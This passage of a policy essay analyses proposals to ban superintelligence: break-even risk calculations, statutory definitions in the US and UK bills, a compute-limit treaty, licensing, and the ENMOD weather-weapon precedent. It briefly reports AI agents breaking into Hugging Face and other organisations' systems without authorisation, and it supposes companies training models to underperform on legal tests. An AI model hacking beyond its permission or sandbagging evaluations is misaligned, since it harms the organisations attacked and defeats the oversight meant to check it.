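The law of attempts also does not punish mere preparation. The judges relied on the fact that Shivpuri kept the packages and went to the station to hand one over, not on the deal he had made in India. Restrictions on precursors target preparation, including by people who do not want to build superintelligence. Since the people they stop may have done nothing wrong, these restrictions have to be justified by the risk they reduce.

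### If somebody can build it

The dilemma depends mostly on premise 3. If a ban were certain to fail whenever superintelligence was possible, there would be no case for it. But if a ban has a decent chance of working in those circumstances, premise 2 no longer matters much, just as buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down.

People usually believe premise 3 because they expect some rival company or country to carry on despite a ban. Signed bans have a mixed record, but premise 3 is true only if a ban would make no difference at all. A ban that only delayed superintelligence by fifteen years would still give safety researchers that much more time to work on controlling it.

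The plausibility of premise 3 also depends on how hard superintelligence would be to build. If it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, few organisations can build it and their data centres are hard to hide, but no law will stop it if it takes only a clever idea and a laptop. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is barely achievable, and only at enormous expense, should therefore find premise 3 less convincing than an enthusiast who expects it to be cheap.

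Ball has a better version of this objection. He accepts that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible. But he and Krishnan argue, in Mowshowitz's account, that preventing this would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse. They object to what a successful ban would require, rather than predicting that a ban would fail. Mowshowitz answered that there must be other choices, though he didn't describe one.

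### How likely does it have to be?

If a ban could partly work, its supporters need to know how likely superintelligence must be for the ban's benefits to outweigh its harms. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Let p be the chance that somebody could build superintelligence while the ban is in force. Let H be the expected loss if somebody does build it, which already allows for the chance that it turns out to be harmless. Let e be the share of that loss that the ban averts, and C the value of the research that the ban prevents. On average the ban saves p × e × H and costs C, so it pays when

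p > C/(eH)

Suppose C is 1 and H is 100, so superintelligence would do a hundred times as much damage as the lost research is worth. If the ban prevents half of that damage, it is worthwhile once p, the probability that superintelligence is possible, is above 2 per cent. If it prevents only a twentieth, p has to be above 20 per cent. If it prevents only a hundredth, the benefit can't outweigh the lost research even if superintelligence is certain to be possible.

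On the first set of numbers, someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 5 per cent should support the ban, even though most people would call that person a firm sceptic. A convinced believer might still oppose it if he or she thinks that H is small (superintelligence will be easy to control) or that e is small (nobody can stop it). This is one reason people's views on feasibility are a poor guide to their views on a ban.

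A ban that stops more of the route to superintelligence also stops more useful research, so its cost, c, usually rises with e, the share of the loss it averts. If the loss is 100, a narrow ban might avert a tenth of it at a cost of 0.1, and would be worthwhile if the probability of superintelligence, p, were above 1 per cent. A broad ban might avert half of the loss at a cost of 10, and would be worthwhile only if p were above 20 per cent. Someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely should generally prefer a narrow ban, even though it averts much less of the loss.

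The formula leaves out at least two costs. Superintelligence might bring great benefits, and a ban that prevents the losses also prevents or delays those. Let B be the expected benefit if somebody builds it. The ban might also push the work towards less careful developers, such as a secret military programme. Let D be the extra loss if one of them builds superintelligence in spite of the ban. Treating e as the chance that the ban holds, the ban now pays when

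p × [e(H − B) − (1 − e)D] > C

The table keeps C at 1 and H at 100. It gives the value of p above which the ban pays.

| What the calculation counts | Ban averts half (e = 0.5) | Ban averts a twentieth (e = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost research only | 2% | 20% |
| Forgone benefits as well (B = 60) | 5% | 50% |
| Less careful developers as well (B = 60, D = 10) | About 7% | Never |

In the bottom right-hand cell, which is awkward for campaigners, the ban rarely stops anyone from building superintelligence but changes who builds it first. It therefore does more harm than good, and the harm grows with the likelihood of superintelligence. With those values of B and D, a ban must hold more than a fifth of the time to do any good. If B is larger than H, as it probably is for many people in the industry, no value of p justifies a ban.

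### Would this justify banning anything?

If H is large enough, the break-even probability becomes absurdly small. Someone who counts all future generations might put H at a million instead of a hundred. Under the simpler formula, a ban that averts half the loss would then be worthwhile at any p above 0.0002 per cent. People can imagine a way for almost any activity to end the world, so the calculation seems to justify banning nearly everything.

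Physicists and their critics had this argument about particle colliders. In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started up a new collider for heavy nuclei. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could convert the nuclei around it and keep going until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. Teams at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also calculated upper limits on the probability from the fact that cosmic rays have never destroyed the Moon. CERN's limit was 1 in 500 million a year, and Brookhaven's main one was 1 in 500,000.

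Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that the Brookhaven collider wasn't worth the risk. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, explains his calculation. Posner first valued the research at $250 million a year, which gave the collider a net benefit of $400 million over its life. He then put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year and the cost of losing the Earth at $600 trillion. Over ten years, with future losses discounted, the expected loss came to about $500 million, which turned the net benefit into a net loss of $100 million.

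Parson showed how easily the answer changes with the assumptions. If the research is worth $200 million a year, the collider is a bad investment even with no risk. If the chance of disaster is CERN's 1 in 500 million, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worth running. Posner had also valued each life at only $50,000, and the usual figure of several million would make the risk far more costly. Parson thought that people would settle such a question by how much danger they were willing to accept for the sake of knowledge, and would produce the numbers afterwards. The illustration above has the same weakness, since changing H from 100 to 20 raises the threshold from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

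Posner also used a shortcut that he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided what a society spends on avoiding a disaster by what the disaster would cost, and took the result as the probability that the spending implies. If the true probability is much higher, the society should spend more. Parson objected that this ignores whether the spending does any good, since it makes no sense to pay for precautions that can't reduce the risk. In the terms used above, Posner had left out e. (He had considered superintelligent machines for his list of catastrophes too, but dropped them because they would need decades of scientific advance.)

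A Harvard Crimson writer asked the university's experimental high-energy physicists whether Posner's calculations were right, and they unanimously said no (*The End of the World as…*). Gary Feldman, a Harvard professor, said that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk isn't zero.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody is entitled to a zero. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

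P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic, because one statistical estimate suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals.

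The collider's safety case did have a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone around to consider the question would be living on one that survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the flawed argument.

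The same formula applies to proofs that AI can't reach human intelligence. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that such a proof is sound and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence during the ban if it isn't. Their p is then 2 per cent, the first break-even point in the illustration. A sceptic would need almost complete confidence in the proof to lower p to one in a million, and the best-known proof, by van Rooij and colleagues, appears to have a gap.

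This doesn't mean that people should ban everything they can't prove safe. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They answered that nobody knows of a plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. For CERN's new Large Hadron Collider, they wanted further work on the chance that its safety case was wrong, not a permanent ban. Independent arguments can shrink that chance a good deal, and CERN had three for why the collider wouldn't produce dangerous black holes, each designed to hold if the one before it failed.

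Unlike the pencil, superintelligence is something companies are deliberately trying to build. It also differs from the strangelet, because AI researchers don't treat it as a remote possibility, though their forecasts are inconsistent. The case for a ban therefore doesn't have to rest on a one-in-a-million chance. But colliders were much easier to stop. Each was a single large machine that depended on public money, and a government could have prevented the whole risk by leaving it switched off. Anyone who does use tiny probabilities to justify a ban also has to count those against it, such as the small chance that a banned superintelligence would have prevented a pandemic that kills billions.

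### Does a ban advertise the goal?

A ban might also lead some people to take superintelligence seriously for the first time, because governments rarely bother to outlaw things they think are useless.

A narrow ban on biological weapons may have encouraged one programme and still helped to end many others. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* reports that Ishii Shiro, the army doctor behind Japan's secret programme, first became convinced that his country needed such weapons when states signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed their use in war. The account begins with "It is said", so it may be only a story. If it is true, the protocol gave Ishii an idea without doing much to stop him, since it didn't restrict acquiring or stockpiling the weapons (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Zanders also thinks that the protocol, by making chemical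 and germ warfare illegitimate, laid the foundations for eliminating both kinds of weapon decades later.

Al-Qaeda's case is better documented. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about them. The two men started a programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Public warnings caught al-Zawahiri's attention, and no ban was involved. If this is a reason not to ban superintelligence, it is also a reason not to campaign about the danger or even mention it.

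A ban is poor evidence of what is possible. About forty years after Henry IV outlawed making gold, Henry VI began to license alchemists to make it, hoping to pay for his wars. Alchemists failed to make gold both under the ban and with licences.

A ban would add little to the publicity superintelligence already gets, since some of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build it. But a ban could reveal what a government privately believes. If the United States, after testing its companies' unreleased models, suddenly moved from dismissing the danger to forbidding the work, other governments might conclude that it had seen something alarming. Some might suspect a trick to slow them down, and others might speed up their own work. The details of a ban could reveal more than the ban itself. A list of forbidden research techniques would show anyone beyond the law's reach where to start,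 whereas a compute threshold would give rivals no new information because everyone in the field knows that compute matters.

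## How can a law define something nobody has seen?

A court can't enforce a ban on superintelligence without a definition, and lawmakers can't rely on everyday usage for one. In September 2026, Trump told the UN that American officials would start writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Used that way, the term would cover all AI, including spam filters.

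In the debate that Shapira published, Dean Ball argued that any statute would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would end up banning many systems people want. He expected a ban on superintelligence to become a ban on the model after next, with regulators allowing GPT-6 and then deciding that GPT-7 was too frightening.

Whether he is right depends on how the law defines what it bans. It could compare the machine with people, test whether the machine could overpower the state, forbid particular skills and research aims, cap the compute, or make developers prove that their systems are safe. Two existing systems illustrate the differences. Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose model, while AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins.

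### Better than people

The American bill defines superintelligence by comparing it with human beings, but its sponsors have published more than one version of the comparison. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release of the same day, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

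The definition had narrowed by 23 September, when the sponsors introduced the bill. Their release, as published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same account of the bill's text.

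These differences change what would be banned. A system that matches people at all kinds of mental work is AGI, so "match or exceed" would ban AGI, while "exceeds" would ban only something better. "Most" also requires more than "a broad range". Suppose a court listed 100 kinds of mental work and found that Astra was at least as good as a competent professional at 45 of them and better at 30. The summary's definition would ban Astra, because 45 is surely a broad range, but the later definition would allow it, because 30 isn't most.

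The choice of human matters even more. None of these descriptions specifies whether the machine has to beat an average adult, a trained professional or the best expert alive. An average adult can't translate Finnish, read an X-ray or draft a contract. Astra might already be better than that person at 80 of the 100 kinds of work, and therefore illegal, but better than the leading expert in each field at only three. Reason magazine's complaint that the bill would criminalise today's AI is plausible if the law means an average adult, and much weaker if it means experts. Congress could largely settle this by adding a few words to the definition.

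Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI needs a clear definition because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting on their own, who recklessly broke the law. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

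Even if the statute chose the right human to compare AI with, a court would need a list of domains and a fair test for each. The flaws that OpenAI's staff found in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would be much more serious in a criminal trial. Companies now want their models to do well on tests, but a company that might lose its charter over a high score would want its model to do badly, and could train it to do so.

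The ban clearly wouldn't cover AlphaFold, because it exceeds people in only one domain. A company might exploit this by putting fifty specialised systems, each the best in its field, behind a single chat window. A court would then have to decide whether they counted as separate systems, which would be legal, or as a single system, which would not.

### Stronger than the state

The British definition is based on the harm an AI system could do, not on its intelligence. ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* before Sobel presented the bill. The draft covers AI systems that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quotes a nearly identical definition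 from the bill as Sobel introduced it. The other clauses described here come from the draft, and the introduced bill may differ in places.

This definition suits the argument for a ban better than one that compares machines with people, because the danger comes mainly from what a system could do to everyone else. A program that could disable the army's communications might be illegal even if it were incompetent at everything else, while a machine that outperformed every mathematician but couldn't harm anybody would be legal. A sceptic who thinks no machine will ever match human understanding can accept this definition without conceding anything about intelligence.

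Alongside its comparison with people, the American bill has a similar test that covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Sobel has separately proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Those three conditions are joined by "and", so a system that could only compromise national security wouldn't qualify.

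Astra is probably legal under the bill's definition. The closest evidence to the contrary is the July break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had accessed four other services. That was a serious crime by ordinary standards, but the agents didn't defeat any of the authorities on the list, and the damage to British security was slight at most.

The wording is unclear in some cases. A model that helps fraudsters avoid arrest lets them "circumvent" the police, though the requirement of serious damage to the country's security would exclude most such cases. It also isn't clear whether a system has to be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The word "can" is harder to interpret, because a trained model that could do nothing from a sealed laboratory could do a great deal with access to the internet and a bank account. If "can" refers to the model as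 its owner has installed it, a developer could legally build an extremely dangerous system by keeping it offline. If it refers to what the model could do once connected, the court has to judge a hypothetical situation.

Nobody will run the decisive test, which would be an attempted coup, so a court would have to rely on staged exercises, tests of separate abilities and experts' opinions about how the army and police would respond. If the sceptics are right, no system will ever meet the definition, and a ban that relied on it alone would impose very little burden. If they are wrong, the damage a system does might be the first conclusive evidence that it meets the definition.

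### Skills and research aims

ControlAI's draft therefore also covers precursors, which the Home Secretary would specify in regulations. There are three kinds:

- **Resources.** The minister would have to list compute, though the draft doesn't set a ceiling. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report how much computing capacity they had.
- **Skills.** The minister would have to list breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons and other dangerous technology.
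- **Research aims.** The draft calls these "accelerants", and the minister would have to list automated AI research.

A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction over the important steps. An AI that ran an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers would have the financial skill. If a person chose each move while an AI hacked into a network, the AI probably wouldn't have the hacking skill.

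Some companies' models can already hack independently. Besides the OpenAI incidents, MeriTalk mentions three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company. The draft wouldn't criminalise merely possessing or selling a model with these abilities, but it would restrict improving them. OpenAI could keep offering Astra, unless ministers used an emergency power to stop it, but it would have to be careful about Astra's successor.

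Under section 7, a developer who deliberately set out to make a material improvement in one of the listed skills would commit an offence. Good intentions would not be a defence, nor would doing the work as part of research for another purpose. A security firm might be guilty if it trained an AI to break into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals did, because the same AI could also break into networks without permission.

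Most developers don't set out to improve a model's hacking, but training it to write better software also makes it better at attacking software. The draft covers these developers if they are reckless. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that the developer's work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, which would be extremely hard while scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is achievable. Section 8 instead presumes a substantial risk whenever the work has materially improved a listed skill. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise wouldn't have. Breaking the minister's rules on precautions in a way connected with the risk would be enough to show this, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

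Under the draft, a developer could in principle go to prison over a coding assistant that had become much better at hacking, even if nobody had proved that superintelligence was possible. The draft doesn't make clear whether the developer could contest the presumption. It mentions "evidence to the contrary" for breaches of the precautions, but not for the risk itself. If developers could contest it, LeCun might testify for the defence that language models will never become superintelligent, Hinton might testify for the prosecution, and a jury would have to choose between them. If they couldn't, Parliament would have settled the question for legal purposes without scientific agreement.

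As a safeguard, the minister would have to give Parliament a written assessment before making rules on precautions. The assessment would have to cover how training might produce each skill, how each precaution would help, and why the rules restricted no more than necessary. The minister would have to review it at least every six months. Individuals would also have a defence if they had not intended to take part in forbidden work, couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

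The rule on automated AI research would cover AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research, from choosing hypotheses to designing chips, if the AI sets or materially influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. It wouldn't depend on any particular skill or on how capable the finished system was. Companies already use AI to build their next models, so the rule could apply as soon as the law came into force. A court would need to know what the AI decided, what a person approved, and when.

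That approval is a loophole. For the listed skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for automated research. A company could have an engineer click "approve" before every stage without reading the plan. Repeating the wording for automated research could close the loophole.

The ban again doesn't cover AlphaFold. Someone might use its predictions to develop a biological weapon, but AlphaFold doesn't choose a goal or carry out the work, so it can't develop weapons independently. The ban would cover a specialised system that designed AI chips without an engineer's approval, even though that system would be no closer than AlphaFold to general intelligence.

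The maximum sentence for automated AI research, as for developing superintelligence itself, is life imprisonment, which is heavier than the American bill's 20 years. A company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it continued. For a company with a turnover of £36.5 billion, the fine could reach £3.65 billion, and a further £5 million a day. Courts would have to confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware, and in most cases order their destruction. (The draft needs another edit. Its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that only tells the minister to review the assessment.)

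The American bill also restricts precursors. Casar said in the release that it would immediately halt AI that builds AI, as well as AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary also lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it.

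### Counting operations

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on limits on compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

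The proposed treaty would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and small companies as well as the largest AI companies.

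An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, working nonstop at full speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs reach perhaps half that speed, so a secret project on the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling.

Astra would stay legal under the treaty, which would restrict new training and let people keep using existing models. But OpenAI couldn't train a successor on anything like the same scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would have forbidden training either model. The American bill would have allowed it, because the bill's pause starts at 10²⁵ operations, though the pause would very probably cover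 Astra, a newer flagship model.

Under this rule, the 2021 version of AlphaFold would not have needed approval because it took too little compute to train. It trained for about eleven days on 128 of Google's processor cores, which comes to less than 10²² operations even at full speed. But a count of operations can't distinguish a specialised system from a general one. A version that took ten times as much compute would have needed approval and monitoring, even though predicting proteins more accurately would not make it any more capable of overthrowing a government.

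A court would need records of how many chips the developer used, for how long and at what speed. These facts are much easier to establish than whether a model surpasses human beings. One difficulty is that developers often build a new model by training an old one further, so the law has to say whether the old model's compute counts. If it doesn't count, a company could split a forbidden training run into several legal ones.

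Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low ceiling on training because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Governments would therefore face the dispute about feasibility again when choosing a ceiling. Someone who thinks language models will never be dangerous would see no reason to set it at 10²⁴ rather than 10³⁰.

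A ceiling also doesn't cover better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. The treaty would therefore restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, including some work on machine learning algorithms, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to check. So Scher and colleagues still have to define precursors. A mathematician could break the research rules without using a computer, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out.

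The treaty would mainly target countries rather than individuals. The coalition could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to pressure a country that refused to cooperate. As a last resort, it could "disrupt" the country's development of superintelligence.

### Making the developer prove it

In his debate with Ball, Tegmark claimed that the law would be quite easy to write and wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Before releasing a system that credible experts thought might do harm, a company would have to convince independent experts that the harms were acceptably small. For a powerful system, it would have to show that the system wouldn't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, and that people could keep it under control. The regulator wouldn't approve the release until the company had shown this.

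Tegmark compared this problem with regulating medicines. Thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. He said that a law against drugs that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would be a poor response, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. Instead, drug companies have to run trials and report all the side effects they find. Tegmark wrongly claimed that thalidomide had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. Nearly all of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed lived in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because the American regulator never approved the drug for morning sickness after a reviewer kept asking for better evidence of safety.

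Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark largely agreed. In practice, a licensing system can have the same effect as a ban. If the rules require developers to show that a very powerful system is controllable, and nobody knows how to do that, the rules forbid the system until someone works out how.

Ball's main reply was that regulators don't usually ask companies to prove a negative. The American aviation authority checks positive claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. It doesn't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Tegmark answered that companies could satisfy a numerical limit in whatever way they liked. He said that before starting construction, the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once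 in 10,000 years.

The reactor is the better comparison for superintelligence because its developer needs permission before building it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still in testing, so requiring permission only for release would not have prevented the attack. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from its design and the failure rates of similar pumps and valves, whereas nobody can predict everything a large model will be able to do after training. A regulator that required a comparable estimate would have to refuse every large model, and if it accepted weaker evidence, it would be guessing at the risk.

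Ball also worried about how far such a regulator's powers would spread. Because AI is useful in almost every industry, a general AI regulator could interfere in almost all of them. He expected businesses and professions that felt threatened by AI to demand conditions unrelated to catastrophe, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses. He preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and compared this to public health inspectors, who check the restaurant that sells a sandwich but not the computers that helped deliver the ham.

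This is a reasonable worry about a broad mandate, but Congress could limit the regulator to a short list of catastrophic harms. Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep such a list short, but he accepted that compensation isn't enough for the worst risks. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, victims could bankrupt the company and still recover almost none of their losses.

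Astra would need a full review under Tegmark's system, while AlphaFold might need a much lighter one, limited to biological risks. The law wouldn't have to define superintelligence, but it would still have to say who counts as a credible expert and how much harm is acceptable. When experts disagree, Tegmark's rule keeps the system off the market, whereas the British definition helps the developer, because a prosecutor has to prove that the system could overpower the state.

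### How much would each definition forbid?

The table compares what each line would do to the two systems, and what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

| The line | Astra | AlphaFold | What a court or regulator would need to know | If superintelligence is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people in most domains | Depends on which people | Legal | Which people, which domains, and the results of fair tests | Nobody breaks the law, unless the human standard is low |
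| Could overpower the state | Probably legal | Legal | What the system could do to the army, police and government | Nobody breaks the law |
| Improves listed skills or automates AI research | Legal, but the next version may not be | Legal | How much each skill improved, and who approved each stage | The restrictions apply anyway |
| New training above 10²⁴ operations | Legal, but a successor of similar size wouldn't be | Legal | How many chips, for how long and at what speed | The restrictions apply anyway |
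| Developer must prove safety | Needs a full review | Needs a light review, or none | Whether the developer's evidence is good enough | The reviews happen anyway |

Ball's imagined system of 2030, which has largely solved mathematics, is a harder test than Astra. A definition that compares AI with people might ban it, depending on how many domains the court counted. The rule on automated AI research would ban it if the system worked without human approval, and the compute ceiling would almost certainly have prevented anyone from training it. Only the British definition based on power would clearly allow it, provided Ball is right that it wouldn't be dangerous.

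So he exaggerates when he suggests that any definition would ban useful systems. Section 3 of the British draft, on its own, would ban very few. But it would do little to stop a developer making steady progress towards something dangerous, because the evidence would come so late. ControlAI's drafters evidently saw this, since they added the rules on skills and research. Those rules would restrict security firms and chip designers straight away.

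People who think superintelligence is impossible could ignore section 3, but not the added rules. Tegmark's approach would also burden them, because a company with a useful model might have to wait years while experts argued about whether anyone could prove it safe.

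## What happened when states tried to ban weapons that might never work?

No court has yet had to apply a definition of superintelligence, but governments have often negotiated over weapons that didn't exist. The results are hard to interpret, because if nobody uses a banned weapon for fifty years, the ban may have stopped them, or the weapon may never have worked. Looking at countries that stayed outside the ban, and at similar weapons that no treaty covered, helps to tell these explanations apart.

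### Weather as a weapon

From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircrews tried to make it rain on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads along which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. They dropped burning cartridges that released particles of silver iodide or lead iodide into promising clouds. Some clouds contain liquid water that is below freezing point. This water freezes around the particles and gives off heat, which can make the cloud grow and produce more rain. The crews flew 2,602 sorties and dropped 47,409 cartridges, hoping to soften the roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

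The programme cost $21.6 million. It was so secret that Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, first learned of it from a newspaper column. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told the Senate in 1972 that no such operation had ever taken place over North Vietnam, and corrected himself two years later.

Pentagon officers believed that the seeding had worked. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War* (1974), the record of a hearing on a possible ban, they claimed to have added between 1 and 7 inches of rain in parts of Laos in June 1971. They gave no figures for unseeded clouds, so nobody could check how much rain would have fallen anyway. Doolin said that if he had been standing underneath, he wouldn't have known the difference between 21 inches of rain and 23. The officers also pointed out that the supply movements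 detected by sensors along the trail fell from more than 9,000 a week at the start of April to fewer than 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon arrives in those months, and one of the two sharpest weekly drops coincided with a typhoon.

Scientists at the time doubted that anyone could do much better. Joanne Simpson, a meteorologist who had made individual tropical clouds produce two or three times their normal rain, told the committee that hitting a target was harder. In southern Florida, suitable clouds appeared on about 30 per cent of summer days, and on about 10 per cent of those days her team got a seeded cloud over a chosen area of 200 square miles. At that rate, an army that wanted rain in a particular place would get it on about 3 per cent of summer days. Steering even an ordinary hurricane would mean redirecting a storm that releases as much heat in a day as 400 hydrogen bombs of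 20 megatons each.

Simpson still wanted a ban. Forecasters depend on measurements from other countries, and she feared that governments would stop sharing data if they suspected their neighbours of using the weather as a weapon. Giving up a weapon that didn't work seemed a small sacrifice to keep the data. A sceptic about superintelligence might be expected to take the same position. Simpson's made sense because the ban she wanted would leave peaceful research alone.

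The resolutions before the committee would have sought a ban on research into weather weapons as well as their use. The treaty that governments signed in 1977, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), is much narrower. Each party promises not to use environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" against another party for military or other hostile purposes. FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* reproduces the text along with the negotiators' definitions of those words. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious disruption or harm to people, resources or other assets. The negotiators also list earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the climate among the effects a forbidden technique might cause.

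Parties may still study and develop such techniques, and the treaty expressly protects peaceful uses. By 1974, more than 60 countries had experimented with peaceful weather modification, mostly with the same methods an army would use. A ban on the methods would have stopped farmers from seeding clouds during a drought.

It is unclear whether ENMOD would have forbidden the campaign that prompted it. By the Pentagon's account, a typical seeding affected a cloud for about half an hour, far less than a season. But crews worked from March to November each year to prolong the rains, and under ideal conditions they could merge several clouds into a storm 20 miles across, covering about 800 square kilometres. The US defence department had asked for a threshold of this kind in 1974, apparently because it wanted to remain free to make fog or rain for tactical purposes. Edith Brown Weiss, of the Brookings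 Institution, had warned the committee that an agreement might ban only techniques neither superpower planned to use, and make the more practical ones look legitimate.

Several governments tried to remove the threshold during the negotiations and at later conferences, but they couldn't reach consensus, according to the UN disarmament office's account of the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

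ENMOD does not provide for routine inspections. A party that suspects a breach can ask the UN secretary-general to convene a committee of experts, or complain to the Security Council, where four parties (the United States, Russia, China and Britain) have vetoes. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026) report in *ENMOD* that nobody has ever made a formal complaint. The treaty now has 78 parties and has had only two review conferences. When the secretary-general asked the parties in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes.

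The second conference, in 1992, followed the Gulf War, in which Iraq had set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Iraq wasn't a party to ENMOD, and lawyers disagreed about whether burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process. The conference did agree that using herbicides to upset a region's ecological balance could break the treaty. This is the clearest case of ENMOD covering a method, spraying herbicides from aeroplanes, that armies had already used on a large scale.

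The difficulty of the technology explains this record better than the treaty does. American crews flew their last seeding mission in July 1972, five years before anyone signed ENMOD and two weeks after a new run of press reports about the programme began. That same month, as FAS notes, the United States renounced hostile climate modification even if it later proved feasible. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, which it would have been unlikely to do if generals had wanted the weapon. France never joined the treaty and has no known weather weapons.

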